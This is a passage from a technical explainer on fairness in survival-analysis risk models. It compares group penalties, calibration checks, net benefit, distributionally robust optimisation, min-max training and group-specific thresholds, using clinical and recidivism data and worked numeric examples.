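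In the linear models, the same penalty had cut the gap in average survival by 63 to 98 percent. Narrowing the gap in average predictions therefore did almost nothing to equalise ranking accuracy in these data. The definition of imparity partly explains this, because moving a whole group's scores up or down does not change the order within any group, and a change in the accuracy of cross-group pairs affects both groups' accuracy.

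Other penalties had larger but inconsistent effects. The individual penalty, which does not use group labels, lowered imparity between races in SEER from 2.52 to 1.98 percent. The log-ratio penalty doubled imparity in FLC, to 1.08 percent.

Zhang and Weiss had reported a more favourable result for a group-penalised Cox model. Its imparity was lower than the ordinary Cox model's on all four of their datasets, for example 13.1 against 17.5 percent on SUPPORT by gender and 11.8 against 22.4 percent on COMPAS by race. The 17.5 percent is hard to reconcile with Hu and Chen's result of only 1.4 percent for the ordinary model on SUPPORT by gender. If men and women are about equally numerous, accuracy among men and accuracy among women must differ by about 35 points to produce an imparity of 17.5 points. That seems implausible for a model with an overall concordance index of 0.74, so the two teams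 may have calculated imparity differently.

A much larger study found some improvement in ranking across groups. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) predicted survival after surgical removal of the prostate for 418,968 US patients, of whom 78.5 percent were White and 13.2 percent Black. The penalty adds up the squared differences between each racial group's average log-risk score and the overall average. The formula has no λ, so the penalty effectively has a weight of 1. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the penalty.

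The cross-group concordance index covers pairs with one patient inside the group and one outside. With the penalty, it rose from 0.678 to 0.692 for Black patients, from 0.689 to 0.693 for Hispanic patients and from 0.696 to 0.702 for Asian patients. For White patients, it started at 0.699 and fell very little. A method that trains for the worst-performing group did slightly better than the penalty for all three minority groups.

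One possible reason is that the ordinary network exaggerated differences between races. It did not use race as a feature, but it used income, insurance and place of treatment. Shrinking an exaggerated difference can improve ranking, as halving group A's partial hazards did in the four-person example. The penalty may also have reduced overfitting. The team trained in batches of 128, which would contain two or three Asian patients on average, and with so few, a group penalty partly acts on differences between individuals. The cross-group index pools the two directions, so it cannot show whether the remaining errors favour one race.

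### Calibration at a stated date

To check calibration, the developer first chooses the time horizon that matters for the decision, such as two years for a waiting list. The developer then compares each group's average predicted risk at that horizon with its observed risk, which is 1 minus the group's Kaplan–Meier survival estimate. Repeating the comparison within bands of predicted risk shows whether errors at low and high risk cancel out in the group average.

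In the four-person example, this check detects miscalibration within the groups that the concordance index and imparity missed. With a re-estimated baseline, the original model predicts 2.08 events in group A and 0.92 in group B, where 2 and 1 occurred. After we divide group A's partial hazards by three, it predicts 1.38 and 1.63. The total is still 3, but the model now predicts more events in group B, which had fewer.

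Errors in predicted risk are harder to detect in small groups. With 200 people, a true risk of 20 percent and no censoring, the observed risk has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. A 5-point gap between predicted and observed risk could therefore be due to chance, and censoring would make the estimate less precise.

Zhang and Weiss use a pass-or-fail test for calibration. They sort each group into ten bands of predicted survival at time t and compare each band's average prediction with its Kaplan–Meier estimate. A model passes if a goodness-of-fit test finds no significant error in any group. It can also pass if the errors are similar across groups, even when the predictions are wrong in every group.

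By this test, the group-penalised Cox model was fairly calibrated on all four datasets and the ordinary Cox model on none. This is surprising because a parity penalty should worsen calibration by group when base rates differ. But a pass does not show how large the errors were, and small groups can pass easily. The dataset on released prisoners in Maryland has only 432 people, so if the researchers tested each of their five folds separately, each band would hold about four people. Reporting each group's error in percentage points, with a confidence interval, would show both the size of the error and how uncertain it is.

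The prostate-cancer study by Do and colleagues uses an integrated calibration index, the average absolute difference between predicted and observed survival over the whole follow-up. The index is useful for comparing models, but for a decision about a fixed period, it can hide a large error at the date that matters. It also uses absolute values, so it does not show which group's risk the model overstates.

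### Evidence from hospital data

The largest comparison of penalties on clinical data used uncensored outcomes. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks on three US databases.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Age, sex, race and ethnicity |
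| Optum (insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Age, sex |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive-care stay over 3 days, over 7 days | Age, sex, race and ethnicity |

This gives 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. For each, they tried separate penalties for statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Equal opportunity means that predictions are equal across groups among patients who had the outcome. Equalised odds means that this also holds among patients who did not have it. Each penalty had two forms, one comparing averages and one comparing whole distributions, and they trained models with each form at ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

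The two penalties that use outcomes lowered ranking accuracy in every group as λ rose, with few exceptions, and generally worsened calibration within groups. For readmission by age in the Stanford data, an equal-opportunity penalty with λ = 10 also cut the measured distance from parity from 0.041 to 0.001, but ranking accuracy fell sharply for all age groups. The effects of the parity penalties varied more. They often reduced accuracy about as much as the outcome-based penalties did, but in some cases, including readmission by age at Stanford, they changed it little.

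In a few cases the parity penalty helped. For readmission at Stanford, the ordinary model ranked patients by risk least accurately among Black patients, with an area under the ROC curve (the concordance index for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.66. A parity penalty with λ = 3.6 raised this to 0.69. But the test set would have contained only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted, so each figure has a sampling error of roughly 0.045. The difference between the models is estimated more precisely than this because both were tested on the same patients, but the gain could still be due to chance.

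Pfohl and colleagues measured calibration error in two ways. Absolute calibration error compares predictions with the event rates in a group. Relative calibration error compares a group's event rate with that of the whole population at the same predicted risk. Both were small in models trained without a penalty. For readmission, the Stanford model overstated each racial group's risk by an average of 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

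The parity penalties often changed absolute calibration much less than the other penalties did, but sometimes they were just as harmful. All the penalties could introduce relative errors between groups, and large ones fell mostly on a few groups. This happened with hospital deaths by age at Stanford, where mortality ranged from about 0.6 percent among patients aged 30 to 44 to 4 percent among those 75 and over. An average over all groups could easily miss such errors.

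The penalties usually made the model less likely to rank a patient who had the outcome above a patient from another group who did not. Sometimes the groups' accuracy on this measure became more similar, improving for at least one group and worsening for others.

*A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* reports similar evidence from stroke prediction, where Engelhard and colleagues (2025) found that parity constraints narrowed the gaps in ranking accuracy between groups but worsened calibration within them. The review also cites work in which existing stroke models had a concordance index of 0.64 to 0.69 for Black people and 0.76 for White people, and newer machine-learning methods did not help. Such a gap may come from weaker data about one group, which a penalty on average predictions cannot fix.

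### Benefit and harm at the treatment threshold

Suppose a guideline recommends a preventive drug to anyone whose ten-year risk is at least 10 percent. The threshold implies a judgement about harm. At a risk of exactly 10 percent, one person in ten would have the event, so the guideline treats the benefit to that person as equal to the burden on the other nine. Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to score a whole policy:

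net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) · r / (1 − r)

Here r is the threshold, n is the number of people in the group, true positives are treated people who would have had the event without treatment, and false positives are treated people who would not. With r = 0.10, each false positive subtracts one-ninth as much from net benefit as a true positive adds. If there is censoring, net benefit is q · [(1 − K) − K · r/(1 − r)], where q is the share of the group above the threshold and K is their Kaplan–Meier survival at the chosen date, measured in people who have not had the treatment.

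Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people. In group 1, 600 people have a risk of 4 percent, 300 have 8 percent and 100 have 20 percent. In group 2, 400 have 6 percent, 400 have 12 percent and 200 have 30 percent. A calibrated model predicts these risks. A second model multiplies these predictions by 1.47 in group 1 and by 0.76 in group 2, so that the average predicted risk in each group is 10 percent.

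| | Group 1, calibrated | Group 1, equal averages | Group 2, calibrated | Group 2, equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 6.8% | 10% | 13.2% | 10% |
| People treated | 100 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| Would have had the event | 20 | 44 | 108 | 60 |
| Would not have had it | 80 | 356 | 492 | 140 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 53.3 | 44.4 |

Equalising average predicted risk makes both groups worse off. In group 1, 300 people with a true risk of 8 percent get a drug that the guideline does not recommend at that risk. In group 2, 400 people with a true risk of 12 percent do not get it, although the guideline recommends it for them. The second model still ranks people perfectly within each group, so a concordance index for each group would not reveal the problem. Treatment rates still differ despite the equal averages, with 40 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of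 group 2 getting the drug.

The example also shows that calibration matters most near the threshold. Lowering the predicted risk from 30 to 23 percent changes no one's treatment, but lowering it from 12 to 9 percent affects 400 people. A developer with limited data should therefore check calibration near the threshold first. If clinicians apply the same guideline threshold to every group, a model that understates one group's risk in effect sets a higher threshold for that group. People in group 2 would need a true risk of 13.2 percent before the model recommended treatment.

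CHARGE-AF estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, without using sex as an input. *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* reports a statistical parity difference of 33 percentage points between women and men aged 65 to 74 in one large US dataset, with women less likely to be above the risk threshold. Sensitivity, the share of people with the event whom the score flags, was 31 points lower for women, while specificity, the share of people without the event whom it does not flag, was 33 points higher. Whether the lower sensitivity matters more than the higher specificity depends on the benefit and burden of what follows a high score, which the parity difference does not measure.

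When treatment is scarce, the ranking of patients becomes more important relative to the guideline threshold. If only 300 people in the example can have the drug, both models rank the same 300 highest, everyone with a true risk of 20 or 30 percent. If supply falls to 200, following the calibrated model's ranking means every dose goes to group 2, for a total net benefit of 44.4. Moving 50 of those doses to the high-risk members of group 1 raises that group's net benefit from 0 to 5.6 but lowers the total to 38.9.

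*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) recommends making this choice explicit. It proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a model is introduced, then plotting the thresholds at which neither the total net benefit nor that of the worst-off group can rise without lowering the other. A group with fewer events has less to gain, because its net benefit cannot exceed its event rate. In the example with unlimited treatment, the calibrated model achieves 16 percent of the maximum net benefit in group 1 and 40 percent in group 2. These percentages compare how well the model serves each group more fairly than the net benefits themselves, 11.1 and 53.3.

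Some researchers now train models to maximise net benefit directly. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) introduce a smooth approximation of net benefit that gradient descent can optimise at a chosen threshold.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Pfohl and co-authors, 2022) compared training with fairness terms against ordinary training followed by a choice of thresholds. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it found that fairness terms typically brought no gain in performance or net benefit. It recommended adjusting thresholds after ordinary training instead. In the drug example, the calibrated model needs no adjustment. The model with equal averages would need thresholds of 14.7 percent in group 1 and 7.6 percent in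 group 2 to recover the same decisions. Using those thresholds would undo the change that equalised the averages.

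## Choosing another method when the penalty does not fit

A group penalty acts on average predictions, so it does little for a model that ranks people within one group inaccurately, and it does harm where the groups' risks really differ. It also allows a model to give similar people different predictions. Other training methods address these problems. For some decisions, it is better to keep the model as it is and change how its predictions are used.

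### Training for the people with the highest losses

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everyone, so a model can fit a minority badly and still do well overall. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share α of the population. Hu and Chen adapted it to survival models. The developer doesn't have to list the groups, choose age cut-offs or decide which combinations of attributes matter.

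Nobody can check every possible subpopulation, so training minimises an upper bound on the worst average:

minimise C · √( average of max(0, Lᵢ − η)² ) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

Lᵢ is person i's loss and η is a cut-off. Each step finds the best η, then adjusts the model, giving no weight to people with losses below η and weighting everyone else in proportion to how far their loss exceeds η. If η is 1, people with losses of 0.5, 2 and 4 get weights in the ratio 0 : 1 : 3.

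The bound is conservative and also protects groups much smaller than α. If a small subpopulation has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, the formula gives the full value of 1 whenever the subpopulation's share is at least 1/C². That threshold is only 0.6 percent for α = 0.1 and about 8 percent for α = 0.3. A developer who sets α = 0.1 to protect groups of 10 percent or more is therefore also training for much smaller sets of people. Some of them may be neglected patients, and others may have errors in their records. On FLC and SEER, raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 tended to improve ranking accuracy but worsen the fairness measures.

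### Why the Cox loss complicates this

The theory behind DRO assumes that each person's loss depends only on that person's record. In the Cox partial likelihood, the term for a person's event also depends on everyone else still at risk. In the earlier example with groups A and B, A1's term is −log(2.0/4.0), or 0.69. Without A2 in the data, the term would be −log(2.0/3.0), or 0.41, even though A1's record is the same.

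Sample splitting deals with the dependence between people's losses by dividing the training data into two halves. The loss for each person in the first half uses only that person and the people in the second half who were still at risk. If we treat the second half as fixed, the losses in the first half no longer depend on one another. The halves then swap roles, and training minimises the average of the two objectives.

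Hu and Chen proved that, under certain conditions, the split objective approaches its population value as the sample size n grows, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The proof does not show how close the split objective is to a robust version of the original Cox loss, because it is unclear what that version should be.

They also tried two alternatives. The simple version ignores the dependence between people and applies DRO to the ordinary Cox terms. The exact version uses the full likelihood and treats the baseline hazard as a set of parameters, so each person's loss depends only on their own record and those parameters. DeepHit has the same difficulty as Cox because its ranking term compares people, while SODEN's loss is already separate for each person.

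Splitting leaves two other problems with the partial likelihood. A censored person's own term is always zero, so DRO can't give that person extra weight even if the model greatly overstates their risk. Early events also tend to have larger losses, so DRO may concentrate on them even when the model predicts them no worse than later ones. If everyone had the same score, the term for an event would be the logarithm of the number of people at risk, which is 8.5 with 5,000 people and 6.9 with 1,000.

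### Results against the penalties

The table shows linear Cox models tuned for low concordance imparity, with averages over ten runs.

| Data and attribute | Training | Concordance index | Imparity (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC, age | Ordinary | 0.803 | 0.54 | 0.174 |
| | Group penalty | 0.797 | 0.34 | 0.149 |
| | DRO, simple | 0.796 | 0.05 | 0.141 |
| | DRO, split | 0.796 | 0.24 | 0.139 |
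| | DRO, exact | 0.782 | 0.98 | 0.392 |
| SUPPORT, gender | Ordinary | 0.603 | 1.43 | 0.230 |
| | Group penalty | 0.603 | 1.42 | 0.230 |
| | DRO, simple | 0.573 | 0.44 | 0.221 |
| | DRO, split | 0.570 | 0.39 | 0.457 |
| | DRO, exact | 0.588 | 0.86 | 0.312 |
| SEER, race | Ordinary | 0.703 | 2.52 | 0.213 |
| | Group penalty | 0.695 | 2.87 | 0.207 |
| | DRO, simple | 0.693 | 2.31 | 0.187 |
| | DRO, split | 0.687 | 2.83 | 0.187 |
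| | DRO, exact | 0.683 | 1.30 | 0.242 |

On FLC and SUPPORT, the simple version had lower imparity than any of the penalised models. It lost almost no ranking accuracy on FLC, where the ordinary model's imparity was already within sampling error. On SUPPORT, the concordance index fell by 4.8 percent, which is 28 percent of the model's advantage over guessing.

Hu and Chen write that the simple version consistently beats the penalties on imparity, but SEER by race is an exception. Imparity there was 1.98 percent with the individual penalty and 2.13 percent with the log-ratio penalty, compared with 2.31 percent for the simple version.

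The simple version improved the Brier score on all three datasets, but the other two versions sometimes made it much worse. Splitting nearly doubled it on SUPPORT, and the exact version more than doubled it on FLC. In the worst case, splitting raised a neural network's score on SUPPORT from 0.242 to 0.639. The network's measure of differences between individuals was exactly zero, so it very probably gave everyone nearly the same, badly wrong survival curve.

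DRO was also less reliable with other models. In neural-network Cox models, the simple version cut imparity from 0.29 to 0.07 percent on FLC and from 1.62 to 1.26 percent on SUPPORT, but barely changed it on SEER. Imparity on FLC was 2.43 percent when Hu and Chen tuned the network on the censoring-based term instead. With DeepHit, imparity by age on SEER fell from 1.45 to 0.80 percent, but the Brier score rose from 0.172 to 0.279. DeepHit's imparity by gender on SUPPORT doubled.

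DRO doesn't use group labels in training, but Hu and Chen still used them to choose α, by comparing groups in the validation data. They leave open how to choose α without labels.

### DRO across several hospitals

Hospitals often cannot share patient records, so in federated training each one trains on its own data and sends only model parameters to a central server. *Fair Federated Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2025) combines this with DRO and pseudo-values. Once every patient has a pseudo-value, the loss is a sum of separate terms for each patient, so the data do not need splitting. Rahman and Purushotham report better fairness and accuracy than existing federated methods.

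The DRO loss is again J(1 − 2S) + S², where J is the pseudo-value and S is the predicted survival probability. It differs from squared error by J − J². That difference had no effect in ordinary training, but it matters in DRO, which compares each person's loss with η. In the nursing-home example, it adds 0.25 to Carl's loss and subtracts 0.75 from Ben's and Dora's, whatever the model predicts. Using squared error would avoid these shifts.

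The server also weights each hospital by its number of patients multiplied by its concordance index on validation data. If two hospitals have equal numbers of patients and indices of 0.60 and 0.75, the first gets 44 percent of the weight and the second 56 percent. This limits the influence of poor local models but gives less weight to the hospital whose patients the model ranks less accurately. Rahman and Purushotham mention that a fairness measure could replace the concordance index in the weights.

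### Improving the worst-off group

If the developer knows which groups matter, they can train the model to directly minimise the loss for the worst-off group. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Outcome Prediction for Medical Treatments*, argue for this min-max approach in cancer care. They object to requiring equal error because a model can meet that requirement by getting worse for the group it serves best.

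Suppose a developer can choose between three models:

| Model | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 20% |
| Q | 9% | 17% |
| R | 18% | 18% |

A rule that requires equal error selects R, although Q is better for both groups. The min-max rule selects Q because Q's worst error is the lowest.

Li and colleagues used active sampling, which draws more training examples from the group that currently has the worst results. On several cancer datasets, this improved predictions for the disadvantaged group without worsening them for the advantaged one. The min-max rule does not guarantee that the advantaged group is unharmed. If a fourth model had an error of 16.9 percent in both groups, the rule would select it over Q, even though group 1's error would nearly double and group 2's would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. A developer can prevent this by limiting how much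 any group's error may rise.

In their prostate-cancer study, Do and colleagues trained a Cox network on the largest of several average losses, one for each racial group and one for the whole cohort. Including the whole-cohort loss helps protect overall accuracy. The method raised the cross-group concordance index to 0.696 for Black patients and 0.697 for Hispanic patients, each 0.004 higher than with the group penalty.

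The group with the highest loss may not be the one the model serves worst. Its outcomes may be harder to predict with any model, or its events may come earlier, which raises their terms in the Cox loss. In a small batch, a group with only two or three patients can also have the highest loss by chance.

Fairness-aware survival modelling (FASM), which Liu, Ning and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to reduce errors in ranking patients by risk, both within and between groups. For example, a model may rank a Black patient who dies as lower risk than a White patient who survives. On US breast cancer data, FASM improved its fairness measures while ranking patients about as well as ordinary survival models. As with the cross-group index, removing all asymmetry between groups could mean predicting some risks wrongly.

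### Allowing for real differences in risk

If one group really has more events, a penalty can compare people with the same outcome instead of whole groups. Xie and Ge (2025), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis*, do this at dates chosen in advance, such as two and three years after release for reoffending. At each date t, they want the prediction to be independent of group among people with the same value of

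Yₜ = 1 if the event was recorded by t, and 0 otherwise

The model here also makes a yes-or-no prediction, predicting an event by date t if the survival probability at t is below 0.5. The fairness criterion is error-rate parity at t, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. Unlike the mutual-information penalty for statistical parity, it therefore allows the higher-risk group to have more predicted events.

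Training needs a smooth penalty, so Xie and Ge use the model's scores in place of yes-or-no predictions. They add random noise to a person's score and estimate how common that noisy score is among people with the same Yₜ and group, then among everyone with the same Yₜ. The penalty is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first estimate to the second. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, but compressing the scores reduces it because the noise then hides the differences between groups.

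Yₜ is also 0 for people censored before t, some of whom may have had the event by then. This can make equal false positive rates look unequal. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the event by t. In both groups, the model flags 70 percent of people who have the event and 10 percent of everyone else. If follow-up is complete in the first group, its measured false positive rate is 80/800, or 10 percent. If a random quarter of the second group leave the study at the start, 50 of its events go unrecorded and count as non-events. Its measured rate is then (80 + 35)/850, or 13.5 percent. The penalty would push that group's scores down to remove a difference that does not exist. Leaving out people with unknown status and reweighting the rest, as the corrected Brier score does, would avoid this if the censoring model is right.

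During training, Xie and Ge let the model give each censored person an invented event time after their last observation. They choose these times to minimise the whole objective, including the fairness penalty. The times are meant to reduce the conflict between fit and fairness, not to estimate when the events happened.

They compared the method with the group penalty and DRO. The table shows results for Cox models, averaged over the chosen dates.

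| Data and model | Training | AUC | True positive gap (points) | False positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLC by gender, linear | Ordinary | 0.737 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| | Group penalty | 0.735 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| | DRO | 0.603 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| | Conditional penalty | 0.744 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| FLC by gender, neural | Ordinary | 0.746 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| | Group penalty | 0.747 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| | DRO | 0.550 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
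| | Conditional penalty | 0.725 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| COMPAS by ethnicity, linear | Ordinary | 0.726 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| | Group penalty | 0.728 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| | DRO | 0.743 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | Conditional penalty | 0.723 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS by ethnicity, neural | Ordinary | 0.730 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| | Group penalty | 0.729 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| | DRO | 0.703 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| | Conditional penalty | 0.691 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

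Unlike the group penalty, the conditional penalty reduced both gaps in every case here. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a slight gain for the linear FLC model to a 5 percent loss for the COMPAS network. DRO did better than the conditional penalty on all three measures for the linear COMPAS model, but it severely worsened the ranking on FLC, where Hu and Chen had found only a small loss. The two teams probably used different settings, which is another reason to test DRO on one's own data before adopting it.

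These gaps are also hard to measure. About 280 of the roughly 1,030 people in the COMPAS test set reoffended, so one more correct flag changes a group's true positive rate by at least a third of a percentage point. A small gap can also mean that the model flags almost nobody. Most people in these two datasets did not have the event, so few predicted survival probabilities may fall below 0.5. A programme that acts at a risk of 10 percent should measure the rates at that threshold.

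Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the invented event times can make predictions worse when used without the penalty. Without the penalty, the AUC fell to 0.50 on FLC and on a dataset of consumer loans, which is no better than guessing. Without the invented times, the true positive gap on the loans was 13.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the full method, but this difference is very uncertain because the test set had only 100 loans.

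Like other penalties on error rates, the conditional penalty is likely to lower accuracy and worsen calibration. It also relies on the recorded outcomes, so it is a poor choice when the records are wrong for one group.

### Treating similar people alike

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of that prediction and those for similar people. The weights fall with distance and are zero beyond a chosen distance. If someone has a log-risk score of 1.0 with a weight of 0.2, and two neighbours have scores of 0.2 and 0.4 with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.42. The difference of 0.58 measures how unusual the person's score is among similar people.

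The penalty is the average of these squared differences. For models that predict survival curves, it compares whole curves over the follow-up period. It needs no group labels. Unlike penalties on pairs of people, it directly identifies the individuals whose predictions stand out.

The difference between a person's predicted risk and their neighbours' average can be zero even when similar people get very different predictions. For example, a person at 30 percent matches the average of two equally weighted neighbours at 10 and 50 percent. The difference is also zero for a person with no neighbours, because they are compared only with themselves. Developers should therefore report how many people have neighbours and check the differences between pairs of people. They should also check whether the scores have been compressed, because halving every log-risk score cuts the penalty to a quarter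 without changing how people are ranked.

In the survival experiments, a larger penalty weight generally reduced the share of people with inconsistent predictions. The effect on accuracy varied by dataset, particularly in the two small ones with 481 and 432 people. The method did not always do better than a standard penalty on pairs.

The definition of similarity largely determines what the method can correct. If it includes postcode and two groups live in different areas, the method will rarely compare people from different groups. A large gap between the groups can then remain even though people defined as similar receive similar predictions.

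### Changing the decision rule

A developer can also keep a calibrated model and change who gets the benefit. The simplest way is to set aside places for each group and fill them with its highest-risk members, which amounts to using a different risk threshold for each group.

Suppose a programme has 100 places. In group 1, 50 people have a 30 percent risk and the rest have a lower risk. In group 2, 100 people have a 40 percent risk.

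| Places for group 1 | Places for group 2 | Future events among those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 35 |

Each place moved to group 1 lowers the expected number of future events among the people chosen by 0.1. The programme can decide whether that reduction is acceptable, and can change its decision later without retraining the model.

If the predicted risks are accurate and the number of places for each group is fixed, choosing the people with the highest risks in each group gives the largest expected number of events among those chosen, because that number is the sum of their true risks. A penalised model can at best match this result, and will do worse if it changes the order within a group. Choosing this way also keeps the original probabilities available for budgets and for advising patients.

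The main objection to group-specific thresholds is that people with the same risk may get different decisions because of their group. That may be unlawful. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. The programme also needs to know everyone's group at the time of the decision, not just during training, so missing group records are a bigger problem. Changing the thresholds cannot correct poor ranking within a group or a biased outcome.

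Some changes to the rule do not use group membership. Maryland already gives 20 percent of its invitations to the people who have waited longest. Suppose older people make up 60 percent of those chosen by risk and 40 percent of those chosen by waiting time. Their overall share is 56 percent, and it would fall to 52 percent if the state gave 40 percent of invitations by waiting time. The change would make the two groups' shares more equal but reach fewer people at high risk.

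If predictions must have equal averages across groups and the model cannot be retrained, a developer can correct the finished model with the method in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*.

### Matching the method to the aim

| Aim | Method | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average predictions | Group penalty | Group labels for training | Wrong average risks if base rates differ |
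| Good predictions for groups that nobody has listed | DRO | Outcomes, plus group labels for tuning and checking | Lower ranking accuracy and sometimes very poor probabilities |
| The same, without pooling hospital records | Federated DRO | Pseudo-values based on all hospitals' data | Hospitals with poor results may get less weight |
| Better predictions for the worst-off known group | Min-max training | Outcomes and group labels for training | Other groups may lose accuracy |
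| Equal error rates at a fixed date | Conditional penalty | Group labels and reliable outcomes up to that date | Worse calibration, and errors if censoring differs between groups |
| Similar predictions for similar people | Local consistency | A defensible measure of similarity | Gaps between groups may remain |
| Chosen shares of a scarce benefit | Reserved places or group thresholds | Calibrated risks and group labels at the time of decision | Different decisions for people with the same risk |
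| Less dependence on predicted risk | More places by waiting time | Waiting times | Fewer high-risk people reached |
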